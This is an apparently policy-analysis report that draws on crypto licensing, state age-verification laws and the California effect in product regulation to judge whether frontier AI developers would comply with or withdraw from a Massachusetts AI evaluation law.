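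If Coinbase had held $50 million in bitcoin for customers in Hawaii, it would have needed another $50 million in cash. At a financing cost of 8 percent a year, the rule would have cost it $4 million annually. Twice as many customers with the same average balance would have doubled that amount, so growth would not have lowered the cost per customer.

New York and Washington avoided this problem by requiring companies to hold the same type and amount of currency they owed customers, so an exchange that had kept its customers' bitcoin already complied. Coinbase accepted the rules in both states but left Hawaii in 2017.

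Hawaii then tried a compromise. In August 2020 it let 12 companies operate without the usual license, under the regulator's supervision, in a trial program called a "sandbox" (Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Hawaii’s Digital Currency Sandbox Underway* (2020)). In 2022 the state extended the trial for two years. During the trial, officials tried to write a special license for digital currency companies but could not come up with one they thought protected consumers well enough, according to Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Hawai‘i Digital Currency Innovation Lab To Conclude*.

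Hawaii officials concluded that digital currency companies' business did not fit the state's money transmission law. Since July 1, 2024, these companies have not needed a money transmitter license in Hawaii, though federal rules still apply. The Block's *Coinbase to offer cryptocurrency services in Hawaii* reported that Coinbase returned that year and credited the change. Hawaii's original reserve rule had been stricter than New York's. The companies' absence probably added to the pressure for change, but the change took seven years.

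### Did the BitLicense fail?

Critics often cite the departures from New York as proof that the BitLicense failed. In *New York Tightens Its Already Strict Rules for Crypto Listings* (2023), the law firm Baker McKenzie says companies applied for very few licenses, the state issued even fewer, and many writers blame the rules for holding back innovation in New York.

The first wave of applications doesn't fit that description well. Twenty-two companies applied, twice the 11 known to have left. The applicants included Coinbase, while Kraken's departure affected only a few thousand people. But the number of companies doesn't measure market share. Bitfinex handled a lot of trading, and exchanges rarely publish customer numbers by state, so nobody can calculate precisely how much of New York's market stayed.

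The critics have a stronger case about delay and the effect on new companies. By January 2017 the department had approved only five firms, two of them through trust charters, according to Finextra's *Coinbase gets NYDFS virtual currency license*. Large companies already in the market could keep earning money while they waited, but a startup had to pay its lawyers before it had any New York customers.

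#### What the measurements can show

The best-known numbers come from *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021), which tests 29 exchanges for signs of fake trading volume, created by having the same party both buy and sell. It treats the three exchanges with a BitLicense as the regulated group. Signs of fake volume include trade sizes whose first digits don't follow the usual pattern, in which 1 is the most common, and fewer of the round amounts that genuine traders tend to choose.

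The licensed exchanges fit these patterns. On the unregulated exchanges, the researchers estimated that faked trades made up more than 70 percent of reported volume on average. This doesn't prove that the license made exchanges honest, because an exchange that faked its volume had good reason not to apply, and New York might have rejected it if it had applied.

No well-known study measures how the BitLicense affected New York's users or startups by comparing them with those in other states before and after 2015. *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?* (2026) uses a similar method to study European Union rules. It compares exchanges that serve regulated markets with global ones in the 15 days before and after April 1, 2025, around when exchanges removed some stablecoins (digital currencies tied to ordinary money) to comply. The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way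 without the rules. That would be hard to establish for New York, because many exchanges shut out its residents at almost the same time as the BitLicense took effect.

#### Did New York's standards spread?

Some of New York's requirements apply to a whole company. The department can inspect a license holder's records wherever they are, and can examine its out-of-state business if that business might affect its operations in New York. A company can't easily keep one management team or cybersecurity program for New Yorkers and another for everyone else, so customers elsewhere probably benefit from New York's rules in these areas too.

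Gemini's New York trust charter also helped it enter Washington, which admitted the company in June 2017 under an agreement by which states recognize each other's trust companies. The Washington Department of Financial Institutions' *Amendments to Washington's Money Transmitter Regulations Bring Clarification for Virtual Currency Companies* (2017) presented this as a model of cooperation between regulators.

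An exchange can much more easily offer different currencies in different states. New York keeps a "Greenlist" of tokens that approved companies can offer with less paperwork, and it cut the list sharply in 2023, according to Jenner & Block's *Virtual Currency Update*. An exchange can hide a token from New Yorkers and keep selling it in Texas, so this part of the rule is much less likely to spread to other states.

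### What carries over to frontier AI

The crypto record shows that companies will block a single state and may stay away for a decade. CoinDesk (2015) reported that Genesis Mining, which claimed more than 50,000 customers, refused anyone with a New York IP address. Exchanges that check customers' identities also know their home addresses, so they can block a state more precisely than most AI developers can.

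Uncertain timing would be an even bigger problem for AI. Suppose a state required approval for each new model and took 90 days to grant it, while a developer released a better model every 120 days. People in the state could use the newest model for only 30 of every 120 days. If approval took 17 months, as Coinbase's did, the developer would have released four more models by then. The developer might still sell its older, approved models in the state, so slow approval could delay releases there without driving the company out.

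Other parts of the comparison are weaker. New York's rule covered small startups, some of which had few customers to share the cost of a $100,000 application, while the main duties in the AI laws fall only on large developers. Kraken also worried about losing business to unlicensed rivals, but a state can identify the few large frontier developers much more easily than it could find every bitcoin exchange.

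Hawaii's reserve rule became more expensive with every dollar that customers deposited, which is why even Coinbase left. Evaluating an AI model costs about the same whether the developer has a thousand users in the state or a million, so a large developer has less reason to leave over an evaluation than Coinbase had to leave Hawaii.

The Massachusetts Senate's provisions don't require permission, so the BitLicense is a better guide to a future approval requirement than to the current bill. Washington's outside security audit is closer to what the Senate passed, although the audit was part of a license application and the Massachusetts evaluations would recur several times a year. Four exchanges left Washington around the time its law passed, but the largest exchange accepted the audit and stayed.

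## Age verification: where websites complied and where they blocked

State age-verification laws require pornography websites to check that their visitors are adults, but the sites don't need anyone's approval to operate. The Massachusetts AI provisions similarly don't require approval, whereas New York made crypto companies apply for a license and wait for an answer. Pornhub, the largest site, complied in the first state to pass an age-verification law and then blocked users in 23 others.

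### What the laws require

Louisiana passed the first of these age verification laws in June 2022, and it took effect on January 1, 2023. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) reports that 25 states had one in force by January 2026. State of Surveillance's online tracker, *Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State (2026)*, counted 27 in November.

Most of the laws cover commercial websites on which more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. This threshold excludes social networks such as Reddit, which host a lot of pornography alongside other content. A covered site must do more than ask visitors to tick a box saying they are 18. Of the 25 laws that Liu and Scheffler compared, 16 allow sites to check government identification, and 18 allow commercial systems that check a person against transaction records or other databases.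 Eighteen forbid sites from keeping personal information after the check.

A site has to pay for age checks, but it can lose far more from visitors who refuse them. In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* (2026), Lin, Zhang and colleagues told 1,635 people that they would watch clips from R-rated films after an outside company verified their age. The researchers had made up the company, and they randomly assigned each person to one of several checks.

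| Check | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Age estimate from an email address | 86% |
| Age estimate from a face scan | 51% |
| Photo of a government ID | 23–27% |
| Government ID with a test that the person is physically present | 18% |

Promising to delete the data made no significant difference to the ID results. Pornhub's visitors might be even less willing to provide ID, because they can find similar videos on another site within seconds.

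The industry's trade group, the Free Speech Coalition, challenged the Texas law, H.B. 1181. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each day a site fails to comply, plus up to $250,000 if any minors gain access as a result. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it six to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). The majority held that the law burdens adults' speech only incidentally and therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The trial court had applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, while the appeals court had applied the most lenient test.

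The decision would only modestly help a state defend mandatory AI risk reports, because it rests on the states' long-standing power to keep sexual material from children, and no comparable tradition supports an AI law.

### Pornhub stayed in Louisiana and left almost everywhere else

Louisiana was unusual in that, when its law took effect, residents could already carry a digital driver's license in LA Wallet, a state-approved app that could confirm someone was an adult without telling the website who they were. Pornhub's owner, the Canadian company Aylo, adopted the check and later reported that its traffic in the state had fallen by about 80 percent.

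Utah's law came next, in May 2023, and Aylo blocked the whole state two days before it took effect. The company has since done the same in almost every state with such a law. The dates below come from *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026), whose list runs to May 2026.

| Year | States where Aylo blocked Pornhub |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Utah, Mississippi, Virginia, Arkansas, Montana, North Carolina |
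| 2024 | Texas, Kansas, Indiana, Idaho, Kentucky, Nebraska, Alabama, Oklahoma |
| 2025 | Florida, South Carolina, Tennessee, Wyoming, South Dakota, North Dakota, Georgia, Arizona, Missouri |

Ohio was the only other state on the list that still had access, and Aylo argues that the wording of Ohio's law does not require it to check ages.

Aylo blocked both Texas, which has about 31 million people, and Florida, which has about 23 million, so it was willing to give up very large markets. A court initially suspended the Texas law, and Aylo kept serving the state without age checks even after the suspension ended. Attorney General Ken Paxton sued the company on February 26, 2024, and it blocked Texans on March 14. Aylo moved faster in Indiana, blocking the state a day before a federal court suspended the law there. Brown and colleagues found no sign that it restored access during the suspension.

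Aylo also kept blocking states after the Supreme Court's decision in June 2025, including Georgia, Arizona and Missouri when their laws took effect. If it had blocked the earlier states to wait for the courts, it would have had no reason to block more after losing.

Indiana later sued Aylo because its investigators could still reach Pornhub through a VPN with a Chicago address. A state judge dismissed the case on November 18, 2026, finding that the law did not require sites to defeat VPNs, according to the trade publication XBIZ (*Aylo Defeats Indiana Lawsuit Over VPN Use to Bypass Age Verification*, 2026). He also wrote that Indiana's reading of the law would take away "the safe harbor of withdrawing". Utah's statute explicitly made sites liable for visitors who used VPNs, but a federal judge blocked it in September (Winslow, *Federal judge sides with porn sites, blocks Utah's tough new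 age-verification law*, 2026).

Indiana's age-verification law applies to websites that people in the state can reach, so a website can end its duty by blocking Indiana visitors. An AI developer could not count on the same result from blocking Massachusetts, because the Senate text does not depend on whether anyone in the state can use the model.

#### France and the United Kingdom

Aylo has treated whole countries in much the same way. It took Pornhub offline in France in June 2025 to protest a new age-check rule, restored it about two weeks later when a court suspended the rule, and withdrew it again in July after a higher court reinstated the rule. In August 2026, *Devant l’Arcom, PornHub dénonce le contrôle d’âge par les sites* (Rees, 2026) reported that Aylo had written to Arcom, the French regulator, to argue against making websites carry out the checks.

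In the United Kingdom, Aylo at first complied, introducing age checks when the Online Safety Act's rules for pornography took effect in July 2025. In February 2026 it stopped accepting new British users, though people who had already verified their age could still log in. By October it also admitted people who passed Apple's built-in iPhone age check, according to *Pornhub UK Login Explained* (Ramsey, 2026), a guide on the technology site Gizmodo.

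The British case suggests that Aylo mainly objects to having to check ages itself. The company campaigns for phones and computers to verify age once, when someone sets them up, and then pass the result to every website. This would move the cost to Apple and Google and bind Aylo's competitors too. Aylo's withdrawals have therefore also been a way of bargaining over who should do the check.

### Where the visitors went

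The laws created a natural experiment because the two biggest sites, which together had about 40 percent of the US market, responded very differently. XVideos, whose owner is based in the Czech Republic, ignored the state laws and stayed open to everyone.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google Trends, which reports how often people in each state search for a term relative to its peak. For each state with a law, they used a method called synthetic control to estimate what searches would have been without the law, based on states that had none and were matched to the state's earlier search patterns. They compared this estimate with actual searches over the three months after the law took effect.

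The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and method in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterward, but they later dropped several search terms and one of the planned tests. The data ran from January 2022 to October 2024, so the study covered Louisiana, Utah, Texas and other early states but not Florida.

| Search term | Change over three months |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
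| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

Searches for XVideos, which ignored the law, rose by 48 percent, but this made up for only part of the 51 percent fall in searches for Pornhub. Out of every 100 searches for the two sites, roughly 75 had been for Pornhub and 25 for XVideos. After the changes there were about 37 for each, so the total fell by about a quarter.

The researchers repeated the analysis with different start dates, statistical methods and groups of states to test whether the results depended on these choices, producing 3,200 estimates. Searches for Pornhub fell in 98 percent of the relevant estimates, and searches for XVideos rose in 98.6 percent. Searches for VPNs rose less consistently, in 80.9 percent. All the exceptions came from estimates that counted from the day a law passed instead of the day it took effect.

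The preprint *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025) calls Pornhub the "compliant" site, but Pornhub was checking ages only in Louisiana and had blocked the other states studied. Searches for Pornhub fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale in Louisiana, compared with 34 points across all the states. By this measure, interest in Pornhub fell about as much when it checked visitors' ages as when it blocked them.

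Searches are an imperfect measure, though. Many people type a site's address directly. Google also locates searchers by their IP address, so a Texan using a VPN may appear to be in Illinois, which would make Pornhub's loss look larger than it was.

#### A closer look at individual browsing

Brown and colleagues avoided this problem with a panel of about 550,000 computers and phones whose owners had agreed to let a research company record their browsing. The researchers knew which state each device belonged to, even if its user turned on a VPN. They compared devices in states that Pornhub blocked with devices elsewhere, before and after each block.

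For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, the results were as follows:

- 50 hours had already been on sites that ignored the law, and stayed there.
- 30 hours continued on sites that restricted access, mostly through VPNs.
- 10 hours moved to sites that ignored the law.
- 10 hours disappeared.

Time on Pornhub fell by 54 percent. Time on XVideos rose by about a third, less than the search data implied. Both studies found changes in the same direction, but the browsing data are better evidence of their size. However, the panel included only adults, covered mostly desktop computers and could not record private browsing.

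Other researchers found similar patterns. Agarwal and colleagues analyzed website traffic in five states with laws and ten without, and found that visitors moved to noncompliant sites while total visits fell. The Phoenix Center (2025), a policy research group critical of the laws, partly repeated the search study with a different method and questioned whether the laws are effective when VPNs are available.

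Many smaller sites ignored the laws too. Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* describes an August 2025 scan of the million most popular websites, run from Texas, Georgia and New York. Among sites that labeled themselves as adult, the researchers detected age checks on fewer than 15 percent in Texas and Georgia. The true share could be higher, because the scan looked for 30 known verification services and could miss checks that appeared only at login.

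### Why large states could not keep Pornhub

These findings help explain why Aylo blocked Texas and Florida as readily as it blocked Wyoming. Suppose a site earns $1 a year from each of its 1 million visitors in a state. If it blocks the state and 46 percent of the viewing continues through VPNs, as it did for Pornhub, the site still earns $460,000 a year.

Now suppose the site complies, a quarter of visitors show an ID, and each check costs 60 cents. Of the 750,000 who refuse, assume that 46 percent use a VPN here as well:

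(250,000 × $0.40) + (345,000 × $1) = $445,000

Blocking is slightly more profitable, even in a bigger state. If the state had ten times as many visitors, both figures would be ten times as large, and complying would cost the site $150,000 instead of $15,000.

The two results are close enough that a cheaper or more trusted age check could reverse their order. At 50 cents a check, complying would leave the site $10,000 better off than blocking. Louisiana's digital license may be why Aylo stayed in that state, although Aylo may also have stayed because it built the system before it learned how many visitors it would lose.

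The calculation leaves out the damage a company would suffer if someone stole its visitors' identity documents, as well as Aylo's reputation. Brown and colleagues suggest that Aylo blocked states partly because it was prominent and had already faced a scandal over videos of child abuse, so it could not ignore the laws as quietly as XVideos did. This conjecture fits the events in Texas, where Aylo left soon after the attorney general sued.

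### Bluesky in Mississippi

Bluesky, a small social network, blocked Mississippi on August 22, 2025. The state's law required social media services to verify every user's age and obtain a parent's consent for minors, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. A trial judge had stopped the state from enforcing the law against members of a trade group, but an appeals court lifted that order. The Supreme Court declined to reinstate the order eight days before Bluesky's block, even though Justice Kavanaugh thought the law was probably unconstitutional.

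Bluesky said that its small team could not spare the resources to build the required systems, and that the block was necessary while the courts reviewed the law. Dreamwidth, an even smaller blogging service, blocked the state soon afterward, while the largest social networks kept operating there.

The penalty seriously threatened a company of Bluesky's size. If a court had counted each unverified user as a violation, 1,000 such users could have cost the company $10 million.

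Bluesky was still willing to do some age checks. In September it introduced them in South Dakota and Wyoming, using an outside service it already used in Britain. Those states' laws let it check only people who wanted to see adult material, whereas Mississippi's law would have made every user pass a check before using the network.

After Bluesky blocked Mississippi, users there could still reach the network through other apps. The block applied only to Bluesky's own app, and the network runs on an open system that lets other companies build apps for the same accounts and posts. A developer that publishes its model's weights would face a similar problem if it tried to withdraw from a state.

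### Apple and Google in Texas and Utah

Apple and Google chose to comply with laws that applied to their app stores. Texas and Utah passed acts in 2025 that require app stores to verify each account holder's age, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and tell app makers each user's age group. Apple lobbied against the Texas law, and both companies objected on privacy grounds. But in October they told app makers how they planned to comply with the Texas law from January 1, 2026, and began preparing for the Utah law, whose main duties were due to start that May.

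They had much stronger reasons to stay than Aylo did. Apple sells both phones and apps in Texas, and a phone without an app store would be hard to sell. The check also happens only once per account, and few people would replace their phone to avoid it.

A federal judge suspended the Texas law nine days before it was due to take effect, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment. Apple then paused its plans for the state, and Texas appealed. The companies had left the lawsuit to a trade group and a student organization while preparing to comply, so they could have kept selling whichever side won. The case did not cover Utah's law.

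### What would change for an AI evaluation

The biggest difference is the cost per user. An age check interrupts every visitor, and most people in the experiment refused to show an ID. An evaluator can test a model without involving its users, so the developer loses no customers because of the test. The cost of the test is also fixed, so a larger state gives a developer more reason to comply, which was not true for Pornhub.

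Competitors that ignored an AI safety law would also matter less than those that ignored age verification. XVideos gained visitors because it was easier to use than a site that required identification or blocked the state. An AI company that skipped an evaluation would save the fee, but its product would be no more convenient. If the law required approval before release, the problem would return, because a company that ignored it could offer a newer model while its rivals waited. The most likely offender would be a foreign developer with no staff or property in the United States, since a state would struggle to collect a penalty from it.

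Blocking the state would also help a developer's competitors. Pornhub's former visitors spent more time on XVideos, and people who lost access to one AI model would probably move to another that was still available in the state. Businesses that had rebuilt their software around a competitor's model might never switch back.

The fines in the Massachusetts Senate text are capped and do not increase with the number of people who use the model, whereas Bluesky faced a possible penalty for every user whose age it failed to check.

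The revenue threshold in the AI laws removes the problem that drove Bluesky out of Mississippi, but companies that can afford to comply may still leave. Reason's *Small Porn Producers Will Be Hurt Most by New Age Verification Laws*, an opinion article, predicted that the age laws would favor large companies such as Pornhub over small studios. Pornhub could afford the checks more easily than a solo performer could, but it left anyway.

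An AI company could copy Aylo's use of withdrawal as a public protest more easily than the rest of its strategy. In Utah, Aylo replaced its site with a video of a performer asking visitors to contact their representatives. When it left Texas, it called the state's law "ineffective, haphazard, and dangerous" (Brown 2024, *Pornhub Pulls Out of Seventh State*). An AI developer could show a similar message to students, programmers and office workers, and its business customers could complain to legislators more openly than Pornhub's visitors could.

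Aylo's protests did little to stop the laws spreading. Only Louisiana's was in force when the company blocked users in Utah, but 27 states had such a law by November 2026. Legislators may have been happy to see Pornhub go. They would find it harder to welcome the loss of an AI tool that local hospitals and universities used every day, but its developer would lose those customers' payments for as long as it blocked the state.

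## The California effect: when one state's rule changed products elsewhere

Legislators who pass a strict state law usually want companies to keep serving the state, rather than block it as Pornhub did, and to follow its rule everywhere else too. Scholars call this the California effect, in which a large market's stricter rule spreads because firms find one standard cheaper than two. It has changed cars, food labels and mobile data plans across the United States. In other cases, companies made a separate product for the strict state or dropped only one feature there.

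### How a strict rule spreads

The political scientist David Vogel (1995) argued in *Trading up* that trade can also push standards up. Many critics of free trade in the early 1990s had feared a "race to the bottom", in which governments would loosen their rules to attract business. In Vogel's account, a company that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to meet that market's rule. Once it has paid to do so, it may ask its own government to adopt the same rule, so that rivals who sell only at home face the same cost. Vogel named the effect after California, whose car emission standards other states had copied.

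The law professor Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, applied the idea to the European Union (EU). Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets five conditions for one government's rule to become a standard elsewhere:

- The government has a large market, so companies would lose more by leaving than by complying.
- It has the regulatory capacity to write good rules and punish companies that break them.
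- It chooses strict rules. A lax rule has no effect on companies that already meet a stricter one.
- It regulates targets that cannot move. Consumers mostly stay where they are, but a bank can shift its money to another country.
- The company's product or conduct is non-divisible, meaning that the company cannot legally, technically or affordably keep different standards for different markets.

A company can comply with a strict rule in one market and sell a different product elsewhere, so whether the rule spreads depends on non-divisibility, the difficulty of making separate versions for different markets. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) treats non-divisibility as the most analytically important part of the theory.

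Non-divisibility can be legal, technical or economic. General Electric's $42 billion bid for Honeywell is an example of the legal kind. American authorities cleared it in 2001, but the EU prohibited it. The two companies could not merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so the EU's decision ended the deal everywhere.

Bradford's technical example was Google, which had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe and so adjusted its practices worldwide to meet European privacy rules. She noted that new technology can remove this kind of obstacle.

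Economic non-divisibility means that a company could make two versions of a product but would lose money by doing so. Dow Chemical announced that all its products would meet the EU's chemical rules, wherever it sold them. Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95 percent of its production.

A simple formula captures the economic case. Suppose a company sells Q units a year nationwide, with a share s of them in the strict state. Meeting the state's rule adds c dollars to the cost of each unit, and keeping a separate version for the state costs F dollars a year. If the company sells the strict version everywhere, it pays c on all the units it sells in other states, although no law there requires it. A single standard is therefore cheaper only if:

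F > c × (1 − s) × Q

Suppose a company sells 10 million units a year, 12 percent of them in California. If the rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit, applying it to the 8.8 million units sold elsewhere would cost $8.8 million a year, so the company should adopt a single standard if a separate California version would cost more than that. If the rule adds $100 per unit, the threshold rises to $880 million a year.

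The state's size makes little difference to this comparison. For a state with 0.2 percent of sales, the $8.8 million threshold rises only to about $10 million. Size matters far more earlier, when the company decides whether to serve the state at all. A tiny state can therefore change a product nationwide if the change is cheap and companies want to keep selling there.

### California's car standards

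Cars are the original example of the California effect, but federal law gave California unusual help. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, but it lets California ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ban. The state has received more than 50 waivers, according to *US: Section 177 States*, a reference page on transport policy. Other states may adopt California's standards in place of the federal ones, but they may not write their own.

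New York applied California's vehicle standards starting with 1993 models, Massachusetts with 1995 models, Vermont with 2000 models, and Maine and Pennsylvania with 2001 models, according to the California Air Resources Board's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2022). California had 11 percent of the country's new car and light truck sales, and these five states brought the total to 23.8 percent. Several more states joined later.

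For years carmakers sold one version of their cars in California and a "49-state" version elsewhere. Bradford herself lists cars among the products that companies can make in different versions for different markets, because manufacturers use different technologies to meet different emission rules. By the late 1990s several northeastern states had adopted California's rules or were considering them, which made selling two versions less attractive, and carmakers agreed to sell cleaner cars nationwide under a voluntary federal program.

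Carmakers could still more easily limit electric cars to certain states. Fiat Chrysler sold its electric 500e only in California and Oregon, and its chief executive said in 2014 that the company lost $14,000 on each one. That loss gave the company a strong reason to sell as few as the rules allowed.

#### Measuring how much of a rule spreads

The best measurement of this kind of spread comes from a Japanese policy. In 2009 Japan began paying buyers roughly $700 to $1,500 toward a new car that beat a fuel economy target for its weight. In *Global Policy Spillovers*, Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026) asked whether the subsidy also changed cars sold in the United States.

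Japanese carmakers sell some models in both countries and others only abroad. The researchers compared the two groups' fuel economy in the American market before and after the subsidy began. The trends had been similar beforehand, which makes it more likely that the subsidy caused the later difference.

The subsidy improved fuel economy by 25.2 percent in Japan and by about a third as much, 8.65 percent, in the affected American models. The researchers found little effect on which models companies introduced or dropped, so the improvement came mainly from redesigning existing models.

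Even a partial spread to the United States can reduce emissions more than the original effect in Japan, because Americans buy more cars and drive them farther. Ito and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for competitors' reactions, carbon dioxide emissions in the two countries together fell by 4.04 times as much as in Japan alone, so roughly three-quarters of the reduction occurred in the United States.

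The subsidy rewarded better cars rather than banning worse ones, so it is an imperfect guide to a state mandate. But Japan accounted for only about 15 to 20 percent of most major Japanese carmakers' worldwide sales, not much more than California's share of the American market. The link between the two countries was strongest for cars built in the same place and shipped to both. A frontier model fits that case well because it is the same product everywhere.

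#### The federal attempt to end California's exception

California's most ambitious car rule would have raised the zero-emission share of new car sales each year until it reached 100% in 2035, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California moves to accelerate to 100% new zero-emission vehicle sales by 2035*. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied for relief from the rule, and in 2025 Congress rescinded the state's authority to enforce it.

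Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal a federal regulation by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. California sued, arguing that a waiver is not a regulation. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the case was still pending in September 2026, when a federal judge blocked the EPA from using the same method on four other waivers, including one from 2009.

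State AI laws do not depend on a federal waiver that Congress could repeal. To override them, Congress would have to pass a law, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate. But AI developers could face a different law in every state, whereas carmakers face at most two sets of emission standards, California's and the federal government's.

According to Bradford, when governments are strict on different points, a company that cannot sell different versions of its product in different places may follow the strictest rule on each point, and so meet a higher standard than any single government requires. An AI developer that applied New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports everywhere and also underwent the audits Illinois requires would already be doing more than either state demands.

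### Vermont's labels and California's data rule

Vermont has about 0.2 percent of the country's population, but its food labeling law briefly changed packaging in every state. From July 1, 2016, the law required labels on many foods made with genetically modified ingredients, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day for each product. In March 2016, General Mills announced that it would label its products nationwide because labeling for only one state would significantly raise its costs. Mars, Kellogg and ConAgra made similar announcements within days.

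The formula explains their choice. Printing an extra line on a box costs almost nothing, so c was close to zero. A separate Vermont box would have required its own print run, and distributors would have had to keep it out of warehouses that also supplied New York and New Hampshire.

The companies worried that shoppers might avoid labeled food. Some smaller brands and slow-selling products disappeared from Vermont. The supermarket chain Price Chopper said about 3,000 products would no longer be available in its stores there, and Coca-Cola warned that some of its less popular drinks might be temporarily unavailable. The law therefore led companies to comply nationwide for some products and withdraw others from Vermont, depending on how much each product earned there.

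Congress overrode Vermont's law four weeks after it took effect. The federal replacement let companies disclose the information through a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Food companies had wanted a single national rule for years, and the prospect of differing state labels gave Congress a reason to act. The replacement required disclosure nationwide, but it was weaker than Vermont's law and barred the state from requiring more.

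California's net neutrality law had a similar effect on AT&T. The company ran a "sponsored data" program, in which businesses paid to keep their services from counting against customers' monthly data limits. The law banned such payments. In March 2021, a few weeks after a federal judge refused to block the law, AT&T announced that it would end the program nationwide.

AT&T said that the internet does not recognize state borders. A Nevada customer might start a sponsored video in Reno and keep watching after driving into California, so the company would have had to change how it counted that customer's data mid-trip. This was a real difficulty, though AT&T could probably have solved it. The company opposed California's law and had good reason to show customers in other states what they had lost because of it. Unlimited data plans had also made the program less valuable, so AT&T gave up less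 by ending it everywhere than it would have a few years earlier.

### Pork for California and pork for everyone else

The Supreme Court let California's Proposition 12 stand in 2023. The law affects a larger share of its market than most state laws do, because California buys about 13 percent of the country's pork. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a separate opinion that this made leaving California unrealistic for many farmers. Many pork companies kept selling there but did not convert all their farms.

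Prices are the clearest sign that the industry split its supply. *When Pigs Fly* (Holyoak, 2024) reports that economists at the US Department of Agriculture found Californians paying 16 percent more for bacon and 41 percent more for pork loin after the full rules took effect on January 1, 2024. If farmers had converted all their barns, much of the extra cost would have reached shoppers in other states too. The sharp increase in California suggests that companies sold specially produced pork there and kept selling cheaper pork elsewhere.

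Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, opposed such laws, but her price figures come from the department's economists. She also reported that California's share of fresh pork consumption fell from 10 percent to 8 percent. If consumption in the rest of the country stayed the same, Californians were eating about 22 percent less fresh pork.

These figures cover only the first months, when compliant pork was scarce, so they may overstate the lasting effect. The farm groups that sued had predicted a 9.2 percent rise in production costs, far less than the increase in the price of loin. Early shortages and the cost of keeping California's pork separate probably account for some of the difference.

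It is harder to establish how much of the country's pork supply has converted. The farm groups told the Supreme Court that about 28 percent of the industry had already moved pregnant pigs from individual crates to some form of group housing. But many group pens are too small to meet California's standard, so that figure overstates how much of the industry was ready.

If California bought 13 percent of every kind of pork, farmers would need to convert about 13 percent of production to supply the state with compliant pork. The true figure could be lower, because the law does not cover ground pork and many cooked products, or higher, if Californians buy an unusually large share of certain cuts. Each pig yields a limited amount of bacon, so a company that needs more compliant bacon has to raise more compliant pigs and sell the rest of the meat elsewhere.

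This last effect would send some compliant pork to states where nobody required it. It is a weak form of the California effect, because shoppers in Ohio might unknowingly buy meat from a California-approved farm, but most Ohio pork would stay the same.

Farmers divided their production because of the costs. Holyoak cites university research finding that compliant barns cost 40 percent more to build than traditional barns, and that lower productivity adds about 15 percent to operating costs. A farmer pays these costs for every pig. Keeping the meat separate is also expensive, but for most of the industry it costs less than rebuilding every barn.

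Massachusetts has a pork law much like California's, and its residents eat about 396 million pounds of pork a year, but the state produces only 1.9 million. A farmer who has already converted a barn for California can sell to Massachusetts at little extra cost. Copying a larger state's rule thus gave Massachusetts access to pork it might have struggled to get if it had acted alone. It could gain the same advantage in AI by accepting an evaluation a developer has already completed for another state.

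### A privacy link that websites can hide

A website can treat California separately much more cheaply than a farmer can. California's Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2020, made many businesses put a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link on their websites. A site can show the link only to visitors who appear to be in California.

In *Setting the Bar Low* (2022), Maggie Van Nortwick and Christo Wilson searched the million most popular websites for the link and found that some sites hid it from people outside California. Counting links is a poor measure of how far the law spread, because many sites have none, often lawfully, since the act exempts most small businesses and any company that does not sell personal data.

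The sites that hid the link had a good financial reason. Displaying it to everyone costs nothing, but each person who uses it may reduce the site's advertising income. If 1 million people outside California visited a site, 5 percent of them opted out and each opt-out reduced its income by $2 a year, the site would lose $100,000 a year by showing everyone the link, while a location check might cost a few thousand dollars.

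Microsoft instead announced in November 2019 that it would extend the law's main rights to customers throughout the United States. Microsoft earns much of its money from software and cloud services, so it had less to lose from opt-outs than a site that depends on advertising. It could also use the decision to show customers that it took privacy seriously, which Bradford considers a separate reason for companies to choose a single standard.

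The law spread more reliably through other legislatures. Five states had passed consumer privacy laws before the 2022–2023 legislative sessions, and Holyoak counted 18 by June 2024. The laws differ in detail, so companies did not get the single standard that the California effect predicts. Holyoak cites an estimate that 50 separate state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years.

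### Companies that withdrew one feature

Massachusetts has tried twice to make carmakers share repair information, with opposite results. Its first law, which followed a popular vote in 2012, required manufacturers to give independent garages the same diagnostic information and tools they sold to their own dealers. In January 2014 the main carmakers' groups agreed to follow similar rules nationwide. Carmakers already had the tools, so providing them in other states cost little, and the agreement reduced the risk that each state would pass its own version of the law.

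Three-quarters of Massachusetts voters approved a second law in 2020. Modern cars send information about their condition to the manufacturer wirelessly. The law required cars with such systems, starting with 2022 models, to have an open platform that would give owners and independent mechanics direct access to that data. Carmakers said that no such platform existed and that building one in a hurry would expose cars to hackers.

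Subaru and Kia responded by disabling their connected services in new cars in Massachusetts. People could still buy the cars, but without features such as starting the engine from a phone and calling for help automatically after a crash. Most other carmakers left their systems on while their trade group sued the state, which had agreed not to enforce the law during the trial. A federal judge rejected the group's challenge in February 2025.

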